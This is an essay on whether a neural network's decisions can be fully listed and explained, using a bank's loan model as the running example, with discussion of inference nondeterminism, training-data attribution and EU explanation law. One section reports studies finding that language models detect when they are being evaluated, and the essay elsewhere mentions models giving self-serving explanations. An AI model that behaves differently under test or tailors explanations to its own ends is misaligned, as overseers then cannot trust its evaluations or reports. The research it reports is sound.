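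The American philosopher John Searle, a former student of Austin's, published a reply in 1977. He argued that Austin had set aside quotations and stage plays to keep a first theory manageable, and had never claimed to give a full account of language. He also accused Derrida of confusing iterability with the permanence of writing. Someone who reads a dead traveller's sentence about setting out for Oxford in 1793, he argued, still takes it to express what the traveller meant. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Derrida/Searle*, replies that Derrida meant his points about writing to apply to speech and thought as well, so he can't have been talking only about the permanence of writing. The two never settled the matter. When a publisher collected Derrida's side of the exchange in *Limited Inc* (1988), Searle declined to include his reply, and the editor summarized it instead.

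Even if Derrida is right about words, little follows about decisions. The bank's refusal letter may later appear in a court file, a newspaper, a novel or any number of other contexts, and readers may interpret it differently in each. But these later uses can't change what the decision depended on when the officer made it. Derrida does extend his claim to "experience" in general, which would include the officer's thoughts as he decided, but the fact that people can quote a sentence in new contexts is weak support for such a broad claim.

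### Searle's Background

Searle argued independently that nobody can spell out everything a sentence relies on. In *Literal Meaning* (1978) he takes the same sentence as McCarthy, "the cat is on the mat", and imagines the cat and the mat drifting through outer space. It is then unclear whether the cat is on the mat or under it. People who use the sentence usually assume gravity, although hardly any of them are thinking about it. Adding "on the surface of the Earth" isn't enough, because someone could hang the cat from wires so that it touches the mat without resting on it.

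Searle gave two reasons why the assumptions can't all be stated. They have no definite number, so nobody would know when to stop, and each sentence that states one has assumptions of its own. He later called these assumptions the *Background*, and came to think that it consists mostly of abilities and habits instead of beliefs. For example, a customer who orders a steak takes for granted that the waiter won't bring it encased in concrete. She has probably never had that thought, but she knows how restaurants work.

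The first reason repeats the qualification problem. The second is stronger, but it shows only that every statement may leave some assumption unstated, not that any particular assumption must always go unstated. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. If the applicant asks whether "income" means income before tax, the bank can tell her. The answer will make new assumptions, and she can ask about those too, but she can't get a statement that leaves nothing further to ask.

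Abilities raise a different difficulty, because a list of sentences is not an ability. But people can describe an ability without treating it as a list of beliefs, as Polanyi did when he described how a cyclist steers. Such a description can explain why the bicycle stays upright without teaching the reader to ride.

Stating the Background can also alter it. If the waiter promises that the steak will come without concrete, the customer may start to doubt the kitchen. Something similar could happen when an auditor questions the loan officer. Wheeler quotes the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who concluded from recordings of brain activity that each new experience slightly changes the whole store of memory. If so, an hour of questions would leave the officer in a slightly different state from the one in which he refused the loan. This makes his context hard to recover but not impossible to state,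 because an accurate description of his earlier state would still be true after the questioning, provided that somebody had recorded that state in time.

### Whether "context" names one kind of thing

In all these arguments, context is something definite that a statement could capture or fail to capture. Graeme Hirst, a computer scientist who works on language, denies this in *Context as a Spurious Concept* (1997). He compares the word "context" with "stressor", a term for anything that causes stress. A traffic jam is a stressor for a driver who hates it but not for one who is glad of the rest. We can identify a stressor only by its effect on someone, not by examining the thing itself. Hirst thinks the same is true of context, and that there can therefore be no general theory of it.

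Hirst directs this mainly at McCarthy, whose logic leaves "context" undefined. He doesn't object to the logic for handling databases, but in conversation people partly create the context as they go. In 1992 the presidential candidate Ross Perot predicted that a trade agreement would make a "giant sucking sound" as jobs went to Mexico. Three years later Jesse Jackson wrote an article on Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and applied the phrase to young people being drawn into prison. Jackson hadn't mentioned Perot or the agreement up to that point, but readers who recognised the phrase brought both into the context. They could not have got that connection from a list of assumptions drawn up beforehand.

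Linguists and philosophers use the word "context" for different things. Mazzarella, Negro and Penco (2022), in *Contexts*, distinguish the text before and after a phrase from the physical and mental features of the situation in which someone uses it. A proof that one of these can't be fully stated might not apply to the other, and neither is the same as the set of things a decision depends on.

Hirst's objection therefore counts against any argument that goes straight from "context has no limits" to a conclusion about a particular decision. It doesn't show that the context of a particular decision can't be listed. Hirst quotes a study of northern lakes that names four main stressors: changes in water level caused by dams, nutrients from a town and its marina, sport fishing, and pollution, some of it airborne from far away. These have nothing in common except their effect on the lakes, and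 the study may leave out minor ones. The ecologists could still list the main stressors because they had chosen particular lakes and could look for whatever affected those lakes.

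## Listing everything a network's output depends on

A person can list everything that a network's output depends on when the network runs on a digital computer, because the computer only applies a fixed program to stored numbers. The ecologists, by comparison, named only the main influences on their lakes. For the bank's small network, the list consists of the applicant's four numbers, the 336 weights, the 33 offsets and the program that multiplies and adds them. This list is a counterexample to Premise 4, which is that nobody can fully state the context of a decision.

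The list for a language model has a few more entries. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the program then picks one. When a setting called *temperature* is zero, the program always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks at random, using numbers that it generates from a starting value called the *seed*, so the same seed gives the same numbers. The output therefore follows from the weights, the input tokens, the program and its settings, the seed, and the order in which the computer does the arithmetic.

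For a model with 8 billion weights and a prompt as long as a novel, the two largest data entries are:

weights: 8 billion × 16 bits = 16 gigabytes

input: 100,000 tokens × 17 bits ≈ 0.2 megabytes

The whole list fits on a cheap memory stick. Each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits to specify, the seed takes a few bytes, and a bare version of the program is tiny compared with the weights.

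Anyone can test whether the list is complete by using it to repeat the computation on a second computer. If the results match to the last bit, nothing that differed between the two runs affected the answer. McCarthy's critic could always think of another way for a boat trip to fail, but a matching result is strong evidence that no faulty chip or other unlisted event changed this answer.

### What is on the list and what mattered

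This list doesn't explain the output to a reader. At 500 numbers to a page, the weights alone would fill 16 million pages. Sarkar accepts that someone could in theory reproduce any of a network's decisions and inspect it in as much detail as they liked, but he argues that weights and activations have to be "summarised, contextualised, and externalised" before they explain anything.

Most entries on a complete list make no difference to a particular decision. In the three-input loan network, both first-layer units output zero for an applicant without debts. The last two weights, 2 and −3, then multiply zero, so changing them would not change her score. To find out which entries mattered, someone has to change them and run the network again.

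However, changing one entry at a time can mislead. If an applicant has a high income and no debts, and either fact alone is enough to secure the loan, changing each one separately suggests that neither mattered. Yet the bank would refuse her if both changed. Nobody can try every combination of changes to billions of weights and thousands of tokens. With a complete list, researchers can run any such experiment while holding everything else fixed, but they still have to work out which experiments to run.

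### Why the same prompt can get different answers

People who send a chatbot the same prompt twice at temperature zero often get two different answers, because the order of the arithmetic changes between runs. The weights and the program stay the same, and the seed has no effect at temperature zero.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because the computer rounds along the way. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds the other 4, so the total is 1,230. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random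 orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same question, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65 percent to 46.64. From that word on, the model was continuing a different text in each run, so the two answers could diverge further.

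Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in the order of addition to the many parts of a chip that work in parallel. Thinking Machines considers this explanation incomplete, because repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results. It attributes the changes to the way servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each of the chip's processing units can do a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some units idle, so the program splits each sum among several units and then combines their partial totals, which changes the order of addition. The answer can therefore depend on the number of other users' requests, though not on their content.

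To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

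The fix is to make the program add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvements to the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same success with another program for running models. In sets of 50 trials, the ordinary version gave up to 18 different outputs per set, while the fixed version gave only one.

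A network's output can also depend on the type and number of chips it runs on. Yuan and colleagues ran models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Across the 12 set-ups, one model with 7 billion weights had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 9,000 tokens in the length of its answers. Both standard deviations fell to zero when the computers used 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format.

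Failed replays revealed that the number of strangers using the service was missing from the list, and once engineers controlled it, replays succeeded. A defender of premise 4 might cite this as support, since hardly anyone would have thought to list that number, but the list can still be completed by recording the batch sizes or removing their influence. Batch sizes make no difference to many decisions anyway. Rounding won't lift an estimate of 0.41 above the bank's limit of 0.6, though it could decide the case of an applicant almost exactly on the limit.

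### The documents behind the weights

A list that includes the weights doesn't need the training data, because the data can affect the output only through the weights. But the data help explain why the weights have the values they do. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water while ignoring the valley it runs through.

Whoever trained the model can list its training data, although the list is enormous. For example, an open model with 32 billion weights learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). At 17 bits each, those tokens would take up nearly 10 terabytes. Companies often keep such data secret, so outsiders usually can't get the list.

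OLMoTrace searches all of this text for passages that match a model's answer word for word, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found documents containing the same words. Liu and colleagues warn that such documents didn't necessarily cause the answer. The model might have written the same sentence without any one of them. The tool can also miss a real source. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), when someone renames the variables in code, OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first for longer passages.

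*Influence functions* try to measure causes directly. They estimate how the model's error on a particular answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give the usual formula, which amounts to:

change in error = −∇L(answer) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

L is the error, and ∇L lists how fast the error would change with each weight. H⁻¹ corrects for the way the weights depend on one another. Suppose there are only two weights, H⁻¹ changes nothing, and ∇L for the answer is (−1, 1). A document whose ∇L is (−2, 1) pushes both weights in the direction that makes the answer more likely, and its result is −(2 + 1) = −3. If a document's ∇L is (−1, −1), its effects on the answer through the two weights cancel out, so its result is −(1 − 1) = 0.

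*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scores all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-weight model learned from. Those passages contain 160 billion tokens, but Liu and colleagues consider influence functions to require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

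The surest way to check the scores given to training passages is to remove some passages, train the model again and see what changes. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MathaMAGICal* with small models that learned arithmetic from a mixture of web pages and exercises. The predicted effects had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones, close to chance, over a whole training run of a model with 86 million weights. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 training steps in a somewhat larger model.

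Even the accurate rankings held for only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the training method, the new ranking of the same blocks of text was almost unrelated to the old one. Findings about kinds of text were more stable. The models learned from worked examples, bare facts such as "412 + 6 = 418", computer code and descriptions in words, and then attempted 200 new problems. When the researchers removed the worked examples partway through training, the model solved none of the problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Removing the descriptions in words made hardly any difference. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of their effect may come from the format rather than the arithmetic.

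When Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 ways of scoring training documents, methods of different kinds also agreed poorly about which documents mattered. Some methods were based on the error, as in the formula above, and others on activations or similar wording. The disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and the two researchers think each kind may capture a different sort of influence.

As with the training pictures that Butler and colleagues analysed, the scores of separate documents don't add up to the effect of a group. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and describes an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a small model less abusive. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores for abusive output reduced such output by at most 10 percent. Targeting about 2 percent of the tokens, instead of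 whole documents, reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10.

The bank could therefore retrain its network without the loans from a recession to test whether they caused it to count new jobs against applicants. It would be much harder to show that one particular loan from 2009 was responsible. If a loan's influence depends on the seed, that loan might have had this effect in the bank's network but not in another trained on the same loans.

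### Systems that look things up

In the cases so far, the whole input is available before the network starts. But many language models can now search the web, open files and run programs, and the results become part of their input. Suppose a bank's model searches for the applicant's employer and finds a news report about redundancies. Nobody could have listed that report beforehand, because the page the model opens depends on what it searches for, and the page's contents can change from day to day.

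The list can still be complete once the decision has been made. The report reached the network as a series of tokens, and the bank can store them with everything else the model received. Whatever led the newspaper to run the story and the search engine to rank it highly affected the decision only through those tokens. This stops the regress of contexts that worried Dreyfus, at least for the output of one model.

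Finding out what mattered to the decision is harder. An auditor can replay the original refusal by feeding the stored report back to the model. But if she changes eight months in the job to eight years, the model may search for something else, and the record won't contain the result. She can let it search the live web, but the web will have changed since the refusal. The problem is worse if the model sent the employer an email, because nobody knows how the employer would have answered a different one.

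### Whether the model treats a case as a test

When an auditor makes up applicants, the model may also recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell tests from real use, using 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more like a test than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

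This measures what models can do when asked, and they may not otherwise consider whether they are being tested. But some do so unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. A model may also distinguish tests from real use without writing anything about it. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple formula applied to the activations separated test prompts from real ones better than chance.

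The weights and the input determine whether a model treats a case as a test, so this isn't an extra entry on the complete list, though it may still have affected the output. Li and colleagues report that several research groups changed the activations connected with being tested and found that the models' behaviour changed in ways that matter for safety. In one of Li and colleagues' own experiments, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so writing style alone seems to affect the judgement.

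The auditor should therefore start from the applicant's real file and change only the number of months. Results from a hundred invented files with neat names and round salaries might reflect how the model responds to tests rather than to real customers' files.

### What nobody can replay

No such list exists for the loan officer. As Sarkar notes, he can't observe the activity of his own nerve cells. His memory is also imperfect, and many things around him may influence him without his noticing. No file stores the strengths of the connections in his brain the way one stores a network's weights.

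A complete list for a brain might be impossible even in principle. A network's weights can take only a limited set of values, but the voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain seem to vary continuously, so stating them exactly might take infinitely many digits. A finite number might be enough if random disturbances mask the smaller differences, but nobody knows how many.

The officer also can't decide the same case again from the same starting point. The bank can load the old weights and rerun her application a thousand times without any run affecting the next. But the officer will remember the applicant, and he may want his second answer to match his first. If he refused her because the queue at the door on 3 March made him hurry, nobody can confirm this by having him decide again under the same conditions without the queue.

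## How much an explanation has to contain

The loan officer can't replay his decision, and nobody has a full record of what it depended on. He still answered the applicant's question, and she may have found his answer adequate. Premise 5 implies that it wasn't, because it requires an explanation to be short and still include everything the decision depended on.

Everyday explanations rarely meet that standard. "The window broke because a boy threw a ball at it" leaves out the thickness of the glass and the open shutters. If such an omission stops it from being an explanation, broken windows are unexplainable too, and being unexplainable in this sense does not set networks or people apart. A defender of premise 5 therefore needs a reason to demand more from explanations of decisions.

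### What a why-question asks

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen worked out a theory of why-questions in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He points out that the words alone don't settle what someone is asking. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he chose the apple over some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the version about giving it back. Van Fraassen therefore describes a why-question by three things:

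Q = (P, X, R)

P is the *topic*, the fact that someone wants explained. X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other alternatives in X are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant under R.

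One of his examples illustrates R. A father asks his son why the porch light is on. Normally "we're expecting guests" is a good answer, and "the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb" is a cheeky one. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, he needs the answer about the switch. Similarly, the applicant wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal, while an engineer might want to know which old loans shaped the weights.

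All three items belong to the context of the question. Van Fraassen denies that each short answer is only a fragment of one complete explanation that an all-knowing being would have. He argues that a being that knew everything but had no particular interests would never ask why. Its knowledge would not be an explanation, because knowledge explains only in relation to a question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else. This claim is stronger than necessary, since one could regard the whole causal story as an ideal and still hold that a short answer explains something.

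Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. If R can be any relation, an astrologer could explain the refusal by the position of Mars. If R has to meet some standard, van Fraassen must accept that good theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting what people observe, which he wanted to avoid. The dilemma matters to his philosophy of science, but it does little to defend premise 5. For a network, an obvious standard is that a fact about the input is relevant only if changing it, alone or together with others, can change the output. Van Fraassen also says that context selects only among factors that are already scientifically relevant.

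### The neighbour who got the loan

Suppose the applicant's neighbour asked the first bank for the same amount. He has the same income and debts, but he has been in his job for six years and she has been in hers for eight months. The network gave him a 0.66 chance of repaying, so the bank lent him the money. She asks why it refused her and not him. The reason is that he has been in his job longer. The bank ran both applications through the same network, and the other three numbers were the same, so the time in the job must account for the whole difference.

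This answer leaves out her income and the 336 weights. The refusal depended on them, but they were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with the general point that someone answering a contrastive question needs to understand only the difference between two cases, and can therefore explain it completely without knowing all the causes.

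The answer changes with the comparison. If she asks about a colleague who started on the same day but earns 90,000 dollars and got the loan, the answer is her income. If she asks about a cousin who borrowed only 8,000, it is the size of the loan. These answers can all be true at once, but listing them together could mislead her into thinking she has to change everything on the list. Van Fraassen discusses a similar case, a fatal car crash that a barrister blames on the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder on the brakes and a town planner on tall shrubs at the corner. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says the driver would have survived without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and says the driver would have survived with better brakes.

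A contrastive answer can be short even when a sufficient reason has to be long. In the earlier example of the bank that decides by coin toss, the smallest sufficient reason usually contains 17 of an applicant's 20 yes-or-no answers. But 20 possible applicants differ from her in a single answer, and the chance that they would all get the same decision as she did is about one in a million. So the bank can almost certainly point to one who would get the other decision and say, "You answered yes to question 7 and she answered no." That explains the difference exactly, but it doesn't help predict any other decision, because the same answer to question 7 might favour the next applicant.

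Some contrasts have no short explanation. If two essays differ in every sentence, a network may give one a higher mark because of hundreds of small differences. Giving up premise 5 means that an explanation doesn't fail merely because it leaves things out, but it doesn't guarantee a short explanation for every contrast.

People also often ask "why?" without naming an alternative. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) argues that this plain question and the contrastive one ("why this rather than that?"), properly understood, can and should be read as equivalent. If so, the plain question doesn't call for a more complete answer.

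If no real neighbour is available, a program can construct one by searching for a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. This gives a *counterfactual explanation*, such as "with two years in the job, you would have got the loan". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats this as a contrastive explanation, but argues that in deep networks it can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that fool the network. For a photograph, the smallest change that reverses the output may be a pattern of pixels too faint for anyone to see. The contrast is then true, but it doesn't refer to anything a person would recognise. The risk is smaller for the bank, because each of its four inputs means something to the applicant.

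### What people leave out

Psychologists have found that people don't ask one another for complete explanations. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew four conclusions from them:

- People want to know why one thing happened instead of another.
- They pick one or two causes from a number that is sometimes infinite, and cognitive biases affect which ones they pick.
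- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. "Applicants like you often fail to repay" is a poor explanation unless it comes with an account of why they fail to.
- They fit the explanation to what they think the other person already believes. The officer wouldn't tell the applicant what a credit card is.

These findings count against premise 5 as a description of what people mean by "explanation". They don't show that people's standards are good, and biased selection is a reason to worry that they aren't. Miller presents the findings as a guide for designers, most of whom, he says, rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

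Sarkar describes an explanation of a single prediction as a translation from the language of computation into the language of practice. Neurologists who used a system for assessing multiple sclerosis, for example, wanted to know how its predictions could fit into a diagnosis. An explanation also compresses information, because people stop understanding when they get too much. Since that limit doesn't rise as models grow, Sarkar expects explanations to lose detail. This is true of explanations meant to summarise the computation, but the answer about the neighbour doesn't summarise the network's 336 weights, and it wouldn't need to be longer if there were a billion.

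To give a short answer, people have to know which question they are answering. Sarkar writes that the situations in which people ask for explanations are "saturated with context". When a boy eats his brother's dessert and his mother asks why, "because I was hungry" may be true, but she wants him to justify morally why he didn't leave each child a dessert. "Because he stole a sausage from me first!" is at least the right kind of answer. The boy understands this without effort, whereas the bank's software gives everybody the same kind of reason. Sarkar suggests that users of very large models may need new ways to specify what they are asking about.

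### Beliefs and goals

When officials explain their decisions, they usually mention what they believed and what they wanted to achieve. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind will often do for machines as well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We usually judge whether a person's decision was justified from the beliefs and goals behind it.
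2. A machine that takes over a person's role should meet the same standard unless there is a special reason for a different one.
3. So an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals will often be enough for a machine, provided that it also predicts what the machine does.

To support the first step, he imagines a council that bans tall buildings. A statement that the council wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed a ban was necessary would be far more useful than brain scans of every member who voted.

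The argument doesn't require networks to have beliefs the way people do. Zerilli follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends treating a thing as a rational agent whenever that makes it easier to predict. The quickest way to predict a chess program is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, because tracing the currents in its chips would take far too long. Zerilli applies the same method to a network that had learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. "It believes that snow means a wolf" is a short explanation, and anyone who hears it can see that the classification was unjustified.

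An explanation that mentions only a few factors can predict surprisingly well. Zerilli cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of a tool that American authorities use to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. The tool takes 137 variables, but its output was predictable from an offender's age and number of previous convictions. As far as anyone knows, the tool isn't a neural network, so the study shows only that a system with many inputs can behave simply.

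Zerilli doesn't require an explanation to be faithful. He discusses a risk tool that never receives an offender's race but uses age and criminal history, which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, and he thinks it would be valuable for that reason, though somewhat misleading. But a reformer who believed it might campaign to remove race from the inputs, which would change nothing.

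He also says an explanation should predict what a machine does at least as well as people's stated reasons predict what they do. That may be a low standard, since people's self-reports are often wrong, and he concedes that it may be impossible to measure. He assumes that machines have no hidden motives, which was reasonable for the risk scorers and classifiers he discusses but is less safe for language models that can tell a test from real use.

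Zerilli accepts that some cases need a deeper account. Engineers need one to repair a fault, and other people need one when they can't tell whether a machine's reason is good. For instance, a system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. The explanation "It believes that asthma lowers the risk" is clear, but a doctor can't judge that reason without learning that hospitals treat such patients more aggressively. Some correlations have no known explanation, and then even a detailed account of the system may not show whether its decision was justified.

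### Units that count for and against

Everyday reasons describe a network from outside. Hornischer and Leitgeb, with their profiles of what each unit counts for and against, look for reasons inside it. To build a profile, they choose a set of situations, such as 1,024 pictures of handwritten digits, and record a unit's activation in each one. They then calculate how strongly the unit speaks for a proposition, such as "this picture shows a 3":

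strength = ½ · ln(odds after ÷ odds before)

The odds before are the odds of picking a 3 when every picture is equally likely. The odds after weight each picture by e raised to the power of the unit's activation for that picture. Suppose two of four pictures are 3s, and the unit has an activation of 2 for the 3s and 0 for the others. The odds rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, so the unit supports "3" with a strength of 1. If it responded to the other two pictures instead, the strength would be −1, and the unit would be evidence against "3".

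A unit could score highly here without affecting the output, so Hornischer and Leitgeb also changed activations in a trained network. They took the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against a digit and pushed their values in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then always stopped recognising it. This is weak evidence, since pushing 20 units that hard might disrupt the classification whatever they represented. Making the network classify pictures of other digits as a chosen digit is a stricter test, and it worked about 60 percent of the time for seven of the ten digits.

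Hornischer and Leitgeb also tried the method on a language model with half a billion weights, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten activations in the last layer reversed 97.9 percent of the model's correct "positive" answers and 98.6 percent of its correct "negative" ones. The task has only two possible answers, and they say that larger models and harder tasks still need testing.

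The method doesn't aim for completeness in the sense of premise 5. The researcher chooses the situations and the propositions, so they are part of the question context. If she asks about sentiment, she learns how strongly a unit indicates praise or criticism, but she learns about the unit's other roles only if she asks about those too.

### True answers that mislead

If many short answers are true, whoever gives the explanation can choose a convenient one. Suppose the bank's network had a fifth input, the applicant's postcode, and would have approved her if she had lived across town. The bank could still tell her truthfully that eight months in a job counted against her. She would conclude that she could only wait, and wouldn't think to ask whether the postcode was a proxy for race.

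Sarkar holds that no explanation is neutral, because every explanation has an intended outcome, and imagines a future model that adapts its explanations to keep people using it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* adds that a user may be unable to tell an explanation drawn from the decision process from one that a separate program made up. It suggests that a plausible story may be better than the truth for a household robot, but says that investigators of a car crash need an explanation based on the system's own process.

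A complete explanation would not solve this problem, because a bank could hand over every weight in its network and still hide its use of postcodes. Other checks work better and don't require a complete explanation. The applicant can choose the contrast herself by asking whether the bank would have lent to her if she lived across town, and an auditor can run the network to check the bank's answer. The auditor can also take a few hundred people who were told that their time in the job was too short, increase that time in their applications, and count how many the network would now approve.

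A regulator can look for patterns that no single applicant could see, but she has to interpret them carefully. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admitted both at about the same rate, but women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Once we know which department a woman applied to, her sex no longer helps explain her rejection. The regulator can likewise compare applicants of different races within one postcode. If their results are alike, the postcode explains the gap better than direct use of race does, and she can then ask whether the bank should be using postcodes at all.

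All these checks require access to the network or to many of its decisions. An applicant who can't get either has to trust the bank's choice of explanation.

### Whether machines face a double standard

In 2019, Zerilli and three colleagues argued that people were holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. They suspected that people did this because they overestimated how transparent human decision-makers are. They thought an explanation that would justify a person's decision should be enough for a machine's, and that some proposed regulations required more than was necessary or helpful.

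Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied by defending the double standard. They accept that people are often opaque, but argue that algorithms should still be more transparent than people in some situations, and they apply this argument to automated driving.

The example of the wolves and huskies gives one reason to ask for a fuller explanation from a network than from a person. When the officer says "you haven't been in your job long enough", the applicant can fill in the rest, because she knows roughly how people think about jobs and debts. The same explanation of a network's decision may leave out a rule that no person would use. A network can also repeat one mistake across thousands of applications before anyone notices. And a fuller explanation is easier to get from a network than from a person, because an auditor can rerun the network as often as she likes.

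These are reasons to demand more testing, and sometimes a look inside the network, but not to demand that the applicant's explanation be complete. The two sides disagree about how much an explanation of a machine's decision should contain, but even the higher standard need not be the one in premise 5.

### What the law asks

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to an automated decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk.

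The court held that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement, but that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. So the court rejected the kind of completeness that premise 5 requires and suggested a contrastive explanation instead. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible story unrelated to how the company reached its rating.

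The company had argued that its methods were trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An official can therefore examine far more than the applicant receives.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 to apply in stages, provides for a further right. It covers decisions that seriously affect a person and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most of those that assess creditworthiness. Whoever uses the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. They therefore have to select which elements to explain, and the article does not specify how.

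Both rights apply only to decisions that involve a machine. If the second bank's officer decided without one, the applicant could not use either right to make him explain the decision, so in this respect the law does have a double standard.
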